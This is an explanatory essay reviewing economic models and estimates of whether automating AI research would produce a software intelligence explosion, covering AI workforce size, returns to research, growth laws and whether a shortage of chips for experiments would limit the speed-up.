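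*Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* works through an example in which AI first matches top experts at ten times their cost. If an expert costs $300 an hour, the AI costs $3,000, so a company with $15 million worth of computing an hour can run 5,000 AIs at once. If each works four times as many hours as a person, together they equal 20,000 experts. That is a large staff, but less than a thousandth the size of Davidson's. The shortage might not last long, because developers quickly find cheaper ways to reach a level of ability they have already reached. The essay suggests it might end within three months.

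Limited memory also reduces the number of AI researchers that can run. Davidson knew that OpenAI's chips couldn't hold 300,000 copies of GPT-4's weights, but one stored copy can serve many tasks at once. However, each task needs its own record of the text it is working on, and the chips have to reread that record for every new token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled a large open model running on all the chips of Nvidia's newest generation sold by the end of 2025. The chips could produce about 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million with 128,000. An AI researcher that has to work with a lot of code and past results is closer to the 128,000-token case, so a count based on short requests could be 40 times too high. This limit is easing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times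 in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

An estimate based on prices also suggests millions of AI workers. At 2025 prices, GPT-5 could do an hour's worth of debugging for $1 to $10, or a full working day's worth for $8 to $80. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, or about $137 million a day. If the company spent all of it at those prices, it could buy 1.7 to 17 million working days of debugging every day.

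But no AI company would spend all its computing on running AI researchers, because researchers need computing for their experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the runs that produced released models made up about 10% of OpenAI's research computing costs in 2024. The share was 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its rival MiniMax. Most of the rest went to experiments, artificial training data and other research. So a company has far more computing than its final training run uses, but most of it is already in use. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of the research behind a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, a hypothetical leading company gives 35% of its computing to experiments and only 6% to running its AI researchers, which is still enough for a million copies thinking 50 times as fast as people.

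Actual use is far below any of these figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for each day of human work. The median researcher was using over $600 worth of AI a day, and the top tenth over $7,000. Davidson's count assumes that AI can replace researchers entirely, so these figures don't refute it. OpenAI's agents still need supervision, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This limits how many agents each researcher can use, even if the chips could run more.

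The human workforce has also grown. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies together employ about 10,000 people, so the 7 million digital workers it projects would outnumber them 700 to one. The ratio for a single company would be higher, perhaps several thousand to one. A multiplier in the hundreds or thousands therefore looks easier to defend than 100,000, at least when AI first reaches expert level.

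### Why 100,000 times the labour is not 100,000 times the speed

Even if Davidson's figure of 100,000 is right, research would not go 100,000 times as fast, because doubling the number of researchers working at once less than doubles the pace. Models of research account for this by raising the amount of labour to a power, λ, whose value strongly affects the speed-up.

| λ | Speed-up from 100,000 times the labour |
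|---|---|
| 0.7, Davidson's value in 2023 | about 3,200 |
| 0.5 | about 316 |
| 0.3 | about 32 |
| 0.1, Kannegieter's proposal | about 3 |

Part of the penalty comes from the work that researchers create for their colleagues, who have to review their code and keep track of what they are doing. One AI researcher told Forethought that in real organisations the "whole pace of development actually slows down the more engineers you add".

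A team of AIs might coordinate better than a team of people, since the copies could share information directly and wouldn't compete for promotion. But no field on record has had its workforce grow 100,000-fold almost overnight, so any value of λ is an extrapolation. The choice of λ makes a 1,000-fold difference between the top and bottom rows of the table.

### Faster thinking and better thinking

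The penalty for adding researchers applies to those working in parallel. A company could instead use the same chips to run fewer AIs at higher speed. Davidson noted that it could swap 10 million AIs thinking at human speed for 100,000 thinking 100 times as fast. Faster AIs finish sooner when each step of the work depends on the one before.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treat copies and speed separately. In simplified form, their model is:

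pace of software progress ∝ (speed × copies^λ)^α × (computing for experiments)^(1 − α)

Here α is the importance of thinking relative to running experiments. They set α at 0.5 and λ at 0.6. With these values, 30 times as many copies speed up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8. Making every researcher think 30 times as fast speeds it up by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5.

With Davidson's figure of 100,000, this model gives a speed-up of 32 if all the extra labour comes from more copies working at human speed. If there are only 1,000 times as many researchers but each thinks 100 times as fast, the speed-up is about 79.

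Chips limit how far a company can go in this direction. In *Takeoff Forecast*, also part of the AI 2027 research, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) expected a leading company in 2027 to run 200,000 copies at about 400 tokens a second each. They thought specialised chips might reach 2,000 tokens a second, but only for fewer copies. Experiments also take just as long even if their designer thinks faster, which is why α is below 1.

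Better thinking has a separate effect, because a large team of average researchers might never have the idea that one excellent researcher would. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster their company would progress if everyone were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. Real companies already have some of their best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that going from today's mix to everyone matching the best would speed up progress by a factor of 2.5, the square root of 6.25.

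On the other hand, copies of a single model may all miss a mistake that a human colleague might notice. Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that this loss of variety would multiply progress by between 0.28 and 0.95. At the lower end, it would more than cancel the benefit of having only excellent researchers. Davidson avoids the question in his 2023 count by assuming that each copy is as good as the average researcher it replaces.

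### The initial speed-up

Davidson and Houlden estimate the initial speed-up, which is how many times faster software improves immediately after AI replaces human researchers. They suppose that 30 equally capable AIs replace each researcher, and that each AI thinks 30 times as fast. That multiplies research labour by 900, far less than the factor of 100,000 in Davidson's essay.

The definition is somewhat arbitrary. As AI improves, its workforce will be equivalent to 10, then 900, then 100,000 times the company's human researchers, and any of these multiples could mark the starting point. Davidson and Houlden thought that starting from a very large multiple would leave out much of the acceleration, because software would already have improved rapidly to make such a workforce possible. Starting from a small one would make the early stages look misleadingly slow. A rough calculation also gives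 a figure close to 900. If the company had 10²¹ FLOP per second for running AI and each human equivalent needed 10¹⁵, it could run a million of them, or 1,000 for each of its 1,000 human researchers.

They collected these estimates of the resulting speed-up:

| Method | Speed-up in software progress | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' overall guesses | 10 | Five interviews |
| The same researchers' guesses for separate gains, combined | 28 | The same five interviews |
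| Effect of having less computing per researcher | 21 | A poll of six people and further guesses |
| List of gains from AI that matches the best coders | 5 | Guessed ranges, multiplied together |
| List of gains from AI that matches the best researchers | 417 | Guessed ranges, multiplied together |
| Production model | 15 | Assumed values of λ and α |

The interviews come from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024, the interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine the same 30-by-30 workforce. One thought three years of normal progress would take two years, and another thought 60 years of progress would take three. The geometric mean of their answers was about a fivefold speed-up in overall AI progress. Software would have to improve about ten times as fast to achieve this, because about half of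 recent progress had come from more computing power, which the scenario didn't accelerate.

When the interviewers asked about particular gains, such as avoiding bugs or running smaller experiments, multiplying the estimates together gave a much higher total. The estimates also varied enormously. For better allocation of staff and computing, one researcher expected a 5% gain and another a gain of 10 to 100 times. Most researchers agreed that the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint.

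Five people are too few to settle much. The interviewers found them through their own professional networks and thought their answers best represented researchers who expect fast progress. The interviews took place before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The interviewees also imagined that computing power would keep growing at its recent rate, while Davidson and Houlden's model holds it constant.

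The estimate of 21 comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland. They reasoned that if researchers think 30 times as fast and the number of chips stays the same, each has a thirtieth as much computing per hour of thought. In an informal Slack poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median answer that they would work at 60% of their normal speed with a tenth of the computing. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because work at leading companies probably depends more on computing. They extended the result to a thirtieth of the computing and concluded that thinking 30 times as fast would speed up progress 7 times. They then guessed that having 30 times as many researchers would multiply this by another 3. With the poll's 60%, the same method would have given about 42, so their adjustment, which was based on judgement, halved the estimate.

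Their lists of gains have an even weaker basis. For AI that matches the best coders but not the best researchers, they guessed that concentrating computing on the most promising project would speed up research by 1.5 to 3 times, and that running smaller experiments and wasting less computing would each speed it up by 1.2 to 2 times. Multiplying these gains and two smaller ones gave 5.8, which they rounded down to 5 and called "just a guess". The same approach gave 417 for AI that matches the best researchers, but they thought that was too high and forecast 25 instead. The gains can easily overlap, since an experiment that is never run can't also save time by having fewer bugs. Multiplying them therefore counts some of the benefit twice, which may also explain why the interviewees' itemised answers came out so much higher than their overall ones.

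The production model gives a speed-up of about 15, the product of 2.8 and 5.5, but these inputs are uncertain. Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence for the value of λ, and the result depends heavily on α. The speed-up would be about 5 if α were 0.3 and about 45 if it were 0.7. The formula also assumes that abundant thinking can partly make up for scarce computing, however scarce it becomes.

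Davidson and Houlden also mention a thought experiment in which an AI company has 30 times fewer researchers, each thinking 30 times more slowly. Anyone who expects that company to make very slow progress has some reason to expect a large speed-up from having 30 times more researchers, each thinking 30 times faster. The thought experiment doesn't show how large the speed-up would be, though. The two changes need not have equal effects, because a company with almost no researchers would leave its chips idle, but even unlimited researchers would have to wait for the chips they had.

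The apparent consistency of several estimates between 10 and 28 is weaker support than it seems, because two of them come from the same interviews and all of them depend on judgements by a small group of people who know each other's work. Nobody had observed a fully automated AI company, so the respondents could not judge from experience.

Davidson and Houlden estimated a speed-up of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Their estimate is lower than most of their sources' because weaker AI would probably have made the easiest improvements before the full workforce arrived. In their simulations, every doubling within the range is equally likely, so a speed-up of 2 to 4 times has the same 25% chance as one of 16 to 32 times.

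They estimate that AI software has recently doubled every three months, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as being able to run twice as many copies. A speed-up of 8 would shorten that to about eleven days, at least at first. A speed-up of 2 would shorten it to six weeks, and a speed-up of 32 to just under three days. These speed-ups are relative to the pace of progress between 2020 and 2024, so they include any acceleration that AI has caused since then, which would make the change when AI replaces the researchers smaller.

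## Would progress keep accelerating or slow down again?

If replacing human researchers made AI software double in eleven days, the next doubling might take nine days or thirteen. Better AI does more research, which shortens the next doubling, but the remaining discoveries are harder to make, which lengthens it. Progress keeps accelerating only if the first effect is stronger.

### The growth law

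Most models of this process borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is software quality, dA/dt is how fast it improves, L is the amount of research labour, and the constant δ sets the overall pace. As before, λ is the power applied to research labour, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

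Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, δ L^λ / A^β. If λ and β are both 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the software's growth rate, while doubling how good the software is halves it. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate would keep falling as the software improved.

After full automation, AI supplies the labour. Suppose the number of chips stays fixed and A measures how efficiently the software uses them. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the growth law gives:

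dA/dt = δ (kA)^λ A^(1−β) = c A^(1+λ−β), where c = δ k^λ

The proportional growth rate is now c A^(λ−β). It rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, falls if λ is smaller, and stays constant if they are equal. Economists usually write the condition for accelerating progress as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to software research.

The ratio is useful because researchers can estimate it from past data. Software can grow at a steady rate only if growth in research labour offsets the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, which requires λ × (growth of labour) = β × (growth of software). So during steady growth, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research labour. If research labour grows at 20% a year and software at 30%, r is 1.5, and software doubles one and a half times each time cumulative research doubles.

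The philosopher Toby Ord derives the same equation but uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, λ/β is 1.2 but Ord's r is 1.1. Both exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but their values are not interchangeable. Here, r always means λ/β.

### From 3.9 months to infinity

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which λ − β is 0.39 and software initially grows at a continuous rate of 0.154 a month. At a constant rate, software would double every 4.5 months, but growth speeds up during the first doubling, so it takes only 3.9 months. The growth rate is then 2^0.39, or 1.31, times its original value, so the second doubling takes 3.0 months and the third 2.3. Because each doubling takes about 24% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total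 of 16.7 months, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on add up to 1. At that point, the equation gives infinitely good software.

The table compares this example with two others that have the same initial growth rate and the same β, 1.01, but a lower λ.

| | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 3.9 months | 4.5 months | 5.2 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.3 months | 4.5 months | 15 months |
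| Tenth doubling | 11 days | 4.5 months | 4.9 years |
| Total improvement after 12 months | 26-fold | 6-fold | 4-fold |
| Total improvement after 16 months | 4,100-fold | 12-fold | 6-fold |

When r is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Software could still improve dramatically within a year. If automation initially cut the doubling time from three months to eleven days and λ − β were −0.39, progress would take almost ten months to slow to its old pace, and software would improve about 200-fold in that time.

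It would also be hard to tell early on whether progress was accelerating. Li and colleagues derive a formula for how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish accelerating progress from a steady pace. If each improvement makes software 5% better and the observer accepts a one-in-twenty chance of error, the number is about 45. In the example with r at 1.39, that many improvements would take more than nine months and make software nine times better. The formula assumes the observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows how often they came at the start, but real observers see only papers, products and whatever companies choose to disclose.

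Nobody using the equation expects software to become infinitely good. After 20 doublings, software would be a million times better, with just over two days left for infinitely many more. The fortieth doubling would take less than five minutes. Chips can't run experiments arbitrarily fast, and some problems have to be solved in sequence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore treats the date when the equation reaches infinity as a sign that something left out of the model must start to matter before then, as physicists often do with infinities in their equations.

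The history of human population shows that a curve can fit a long stretch of accelerating growth and still be useless near its end. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) reports that the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but later doublings took 140, 60 and 40 years. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a similar accelerating curve to two thousand years of data and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues pointed out that the population was still finite a month before that date.

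Ord shows that if dA/dt were A log A instead of a power of A, growth would speed up forever without reaching infinity on any date. A fixed delay in each round of improvement would also keep growth from reaching infinity on any date.

### How large is r?

Davidson's 2023 model used an r of 1.25. Epoch AI later estimated r at about 1.4 for the image-recognition test he based his figure on. Davidson and colleagues also cite Epoch AI's estimates for other kinds of software: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

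Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) made r central to the debate. It compared how fast software had improved in several fields with how fast research input had grown. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the resulting range for r as 1 to 4. Eth and Davidson considered 0.5 to 2 reasonable after allowing for limits on computing power for experiments. Davidson and colleagues then put the chance that software improvements alone would sustain accelerating progress at about 50%.

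Davidson and Houlden started from similar evidence. They raised their estimate of r because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper to run, and lowered it because chips for experiments are limited. Their median is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that r is above 1 at about 60%.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured research input by counting published papers on computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language. They compared the growth in papers with existing estimates of software progress in each field. Their central estimates were all above 1, but only the language model estimate had a 90% interval that excluded values below 1.

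Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. The company's spending on computing grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85, while language models' software efficiency grew at about 1.1. They gave computing two thirds of the weight because it took up about two thirds of research spending. If labour has the remaining third, total research input grew at about 1.15 a year and r is about 0.96, half the value they got for language models by counting papers.

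| Estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | 1.25 | |
| Eth and Davidson | | 1 to 4 |
| Eth and Davidson, allowing for limited experiments | | 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, reinforcement learning papers | Above 1 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
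| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI's growth | 0.96 | |

The rows are not fully comparable. Davidson and Houlden allow for limited experiments in their figure, but Ho and Whitfill don't in theirs. Under one common assumption about experiments, Ho and Whitfill would have to divide their estimates by three, which would put them all below 1. The estimates also share a good deal of evidence. Eth and Davidson relied heavily on the same Epoch AI analysis as Davidson and Houlden, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two independent studies.

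Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, used Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how quickly progress might accelerate. The paper has more than 20 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Davidson, and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They averaged the central estimates for the three fields and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, the source of the 0.39 in the example. They assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months, and calculated that after about 17 months software would be improving ten times as fast, making a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks. The similarity between this 17 months and the 16.7 months in the example is a coincidence. On the same assumption about the first doubling, the equation reaches infinity at 19 months.

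A λ of 1.40 is strange because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although researchers working in parallel should get in each other's way. Ord and Tadepalli both assume that λ is at most 1, and Davidson and Houlden use 0.6. Chan and colleagues give no reason for their higher value. It may mean little on its own, because data from a period of steady growth determine only the ratio of λ to β, so many pairs of values fit equally well.

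The choice of λ and β strongly affects how fast an explosion would be, even when r is the same. Suppose r stays at 1.39 but λ is 0.6, which makes β about 0.43. Each doubling then takes 11% less time than the last instead of 24% less. A tenfold speed-up requires about 20 doublings instead of 8.5, and with the same initial growth rate the equation reaches infinity after 39 months instead of 16.7. So people who agree on r could still disagree about whether the acceleration would take one year or three.

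AI could also improve chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that r is about 4 for chip design, and that the r values of feedback loops add up when the loops operate together. They put the chance of accelerating progress at about 75% if AI improves both software and chip design, and at about 90% if AI and robots also build the chip factories. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) derives a general condition for explosive growth when research in one sector makes research in others more productive and higher output funds more research. The hardware loops are slower than the software loop because factories take years to build, so an r below 1 for software might only delay the acceleration.

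### What could make the estimates wrong?

Nobody has a good count of the research that produced past improvements. Counting papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which carry information past some of a network's layers and came from computer vision. OpenAI's staff numbers leave out academics whose work the company used. Ho and Whitfill think academic research probably grew more slowly than research at companies, so including it would lower the measured growth of research input and raise the estimate of r. But if they added every paper on computer vision, they would also count a lot of work that never helped language models.

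Measurements of software progress have a different weakness, because software and computing power improved together. Some methods, such as the transformer (the network design behind modern language models), help much more in large training runs than in small ones. If growing computing power caused some of the gains that researchers credit to software, r would be lower once the number of chips stopped growing.

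This effect could be very large. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations, then estimated each one's effect at the scale of the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli reports that changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed only 2.6, or growth of 0.09 a year. With research labour growing at 0.86 a year, r would be about 0.1, and any explosion would fizzle out immediately.

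That value is probably much too low for a leading AI company. Even if the company never bought another chip, it would still have enough computing power to gain from new methods that work best at large scale. It would lose only the extra benefit that older methods bring as training runs grow. Nobody has measured how much of past progress came from this extra benefit.

Tests of fixed tasks also measure only part of the progress in software. Researchers can measure how much less computing power it takes to reach a certain score on an image-recognition test, but this doesn't measure how much better AI has become at research. Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, including better ways for it to use tools. Counting these would raise r. The estimates also mostly concern the computing power needed to train a model, while the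 number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to use one. These two requirements may not fall at the same rate.

Even with perfect data from the past, forecasting would require a huge extrapolation. Economists developed the growth law for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, not for a research workforce that grows a thousandfold. The law also sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. If a company had infinitely many researchers, the equation would give infinite progress at once, even though experiments would still take time. Ho and Whitfill therefore argue for controlled experiments, including some to measure how much past progress came from better training data. If most of it did, they would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely.

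### Cheaper AI or more capable AI?

The growth law treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace an excellent one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. The same assumption implies that enough copies of a poor AI can replace a good one. Ord points out that a model based on this assumption describes an explosion in the amount of labour, not in intelligence.

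Tadepalli's own model divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. For example, an AI that already writes code becomes more efficient if it writes better code with the same computing power. The numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. As in Davidson's 2023 model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so unfinished tasks hold back the rest.

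If AI only became more efficient, it would do vast amounts of work on the tasks it could already do, while people struggled to keep up on the others. If AI only became more capable, it could take on more tasks, but the company would have to spread the same fixed AI workforce across them. Accelerating progress therefore requires both kinds of improvement, and Tadepalli derives a separate condition for each:

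- efficiency: λη/β > 1
- capability: λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

When software improves by 1%, output per unit of computing rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The smaller of η and μ determines whether progress accelerates in the long run. Progress can accelerate without full automation, provided the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero fast enough.

The efficiency ratio is essentially the older r, applied to the cost of running AI. Tadepalli combined four estimates of efficiency growth into a rate of 0.92 a year. Dividing that rate by the growth of research labour, 0.86, gives a ratio of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. A fall of about 6% would bring the ratio below 1.

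Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so capability was harder to measure. Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributed 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. He estimated from the range of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. With σ at 0.61, the value in Epoch AI's *GATE*, the capability ratio is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

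Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges of published estimates. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. In 7%, only efficiency improved fast enough, and in the remaining 7%, neither did. He warns that the data are too poor to treat the 49% as the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it had the lower ratio in 80% of the simulations. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%.

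The high capability ratio depends on measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. METR's 96 timed tasks cover software and research problems that people have already solved. Some of the hardest parts of AI research, such as noticing that a promising project won't work, might take an expert only a few minutes. If AI remained bad at these while completing ever longer programming projects, the need for people would still limit progress, and the time horizon would show little of this limit.

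Tadepalli's model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments. Because it treats better performance on an existing task only as efficiency, it can't represent an explosion caused by AI choosing what to research much better than any person. If AI takes over every research task, the capability condition no longer matters, and the outcome again depends on whether the older r is above 1.

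## Could a shortage of chips for experiments hold progress back?

Even with r above 1, progress could stall if AI researchers spent most of their time waiting for chips. AI research is largely trial and error. Researchers think of a new training method, train a few models with it and see whether they turn out better. Each trial takes computing power, and a company that replaces 1,000 researchers with a million AIs still has the same chips. The AIs can choose trials more carefully, but once they waste no computing power, adding more AIs doesn't allow more trials. Because ideas get harder to find, each discovery takes more trials than the last, so with a fixed number of chips progress would eventually slow.

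### The ceiling on speed

Economists can express this objection with the formula that Davidson used for automated tasks in 2023, this time applied to chips and labour:

pace of research = [w × chips^ρ + (1 − w) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Chips and labour both start at 1, and w is the weight of chips. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, w is also the share spent on chips. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Without more chips, unlimited labour can raise the pace only to (1/w)^(σ/(1 − σ)).

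Suppose w is 0.3. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and unlimited labour makes research 3.3 times as fast. If σ is about 0.67, the exponent is 2 and the ceiling is 11 times. If σ is about 0.83, the exponent is 5 and the ceiling is about 410 times. All three values of σ are within the range that economists consider. Tadepalli reports that models of AI-driven growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67, and that 0.83 is the upper limit in Epoch AI's *GATE*.

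| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 900 times | 3.3 | 9.6 | 39 | 120 |
| 100,000 times | 3.3 | 11 | 140 | 3,200 |
| Unlimited | 3.3 | 11 | 410 | No limit |

With ten times the labour, σ makes little difference to the speed-up, so a company in the early stages of automation would learn little about the maximum speed-up it could reach. Davidson and Houlden expected a workforce equivalent to 900 times today's to make software progress about 8 times as fast, which is possible in every column except the first. σ makes a large difference later, when the question is whether progress can keep accelerating.

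The ceilings also depend on w, the weight given to chips. Ho and Whitfill put computing at about two thirds of OpenAI's research spending. If w is two thirds, the ceilings fall from 3.3 to 1.5, from 11 to 2.3, and from 410 to 7.6.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when software progress could accelerate without limit on a fixed number of chips:

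- If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of the weight has to be above 1.
- If σ is below 1, new ideas have to get easier to find as software improves.

When σ is 1 and chips have two thirds of the weight, r has to be above 3, so Ho and Whitfill's estimates would all be too low. Whitfill and Wu thought it implausible that ideas get easier to find, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. But these conditions concern the long run, and if σ is 0.83, research could become a hundred times faster before the shortage of chips stopped the acceleration.

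### What AI companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu also made the first estimate of σ for AI research itself. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing gets cheaper relative to staff, a company buys more of it per employee, and σ determines how much more:

log(computing per employee) = σ × log(wage ÷ price of computing) + constant

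If the relative price of computing halves and σ is 0.5, computing per employee rises by 41%. If σ is 2, it quadruples.

Much of the data consists of estimates. The staff numbers, from the company database PitchBook, include people who don't do research. Company accounts gave reliable wages for DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They based the price of computing on the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using.

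Whitfill and Wu had the least evidence on research computing. The news site The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, so they estimated every company's research computing in every year as one third of its training computing. That ratio is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs made up only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in the same year. The wrong ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

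Their baseline model gave a σ of 2.58, meaning labour can replace chips very easily. They then tried a model in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, and σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the company also runs more large experiments.

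Both results come from the falling share of spending that went to wages. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, so in the baseline model companies were shifting their spending towards the input that was getting cheaper. Buyers do that when one input can easily replace another. But the largest training runs grew faster than the price of computing fell, so an experiment on that scale became more expensive relative to wages. In the frontier-experiment model, companies were therefore spending a growing share on the input that was getting more expensive. Buyers do that when they can't easily replace it, as with heating when fuel prices rise.

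Whitfill and Wu had better data for the baseline model. But taking account of the size of training runs completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if that model were right. The baseline estimate is also less stable than it appears. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, using data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 using a different calculation of computing prices. A σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling on the pace of progress, but with w at 0.3 that ceiling is over 20,000 times today's pace.

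The frontier-experiment estimate stays near zero or below it in every check, but the data behind it are a poor guide to what happens when experiments run short. Research computing is always a third of training computing in those data, so the number of large experiments each company could run never changes. Whitfill and Wu warned that the estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on chips mixed, and think the effect of a shortage depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the largest scale. But they can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and more research might improve those predictions.

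### Davidson's reply

Davidson answered the objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, April 2025), a few months before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates. He was responding to an Epoch AI post that took a σ of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing. With that σ, and if chips have a weight of 0.5, as Davidson assumed throughout, research could reach at most about six times its current pace.

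He doubted that the number applies to AI research. Estimates of σ from the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which gives ceilings from 2 to about 100. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to equipment often varies only about twofold, while automation could change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. And AI researchers can run smaller experiments, an option with no close equivalent in a washing-machine factory. These are good reasons to distrust 0.7, but most of them only make σ more uncertain and don't show that it is higher.

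Davidson also pointed out that σ tends to be higher when economists measure it over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones suggested that firms with plenty of labour eventually invent ways of working that make good use of it. Davidson thought that fast-thinking AIs might reorganise research in days or weeks. But working out how to do AI research with few chips may itself take many experiments. As an extreme example of labour replacing chips, Davidson imagined infinitely many AIs doing an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. He accepted that this isn't feasible. It also wouldn't save chips, because the AIs themselves run on chips and would use far more computing than the experiment.

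His argument about smaller experiments is much stronger. Researchers need experimental results, and if software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Eth and Davidson also noted that better algorithms have made experiments cheaper in the past. Each doubling of software quality then doubles both the AI workforce and the number of experiments. In the formula, doubling both inputs doubles the output whatever σ is, so the condition for accelerating progress is again that r is above 1.

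A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and that a fixed number of chips can run only so many of them. Davidson gave two answers. The first is that researchers might learn to extrapolate from experiments using ever smaller fractions of the company's computing. The second is that algorithms had kept improving over the previous ten years, even though training runs had grown faster than the supply of chips and the world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments. But the growth of training runs may itself have caused much of the measured improvement, which weakens this evidence.

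The gains from choosing better experiments are harder to quantify. Davidson expected abundant AI labour to produce better ideas and experimental designs, stop unpromising runs early and make every part of the software more efficient. After discussing such gains with AI researchers, he considered a ceiling below 10 implausible and doubted one below 30, so he put σ between 0.83 and 1. That range depends on both his judgement about the ceiling and the weight he chose. If chips have two thirds of the weight, a ceiling of 30 requires a σ of about 0.89.

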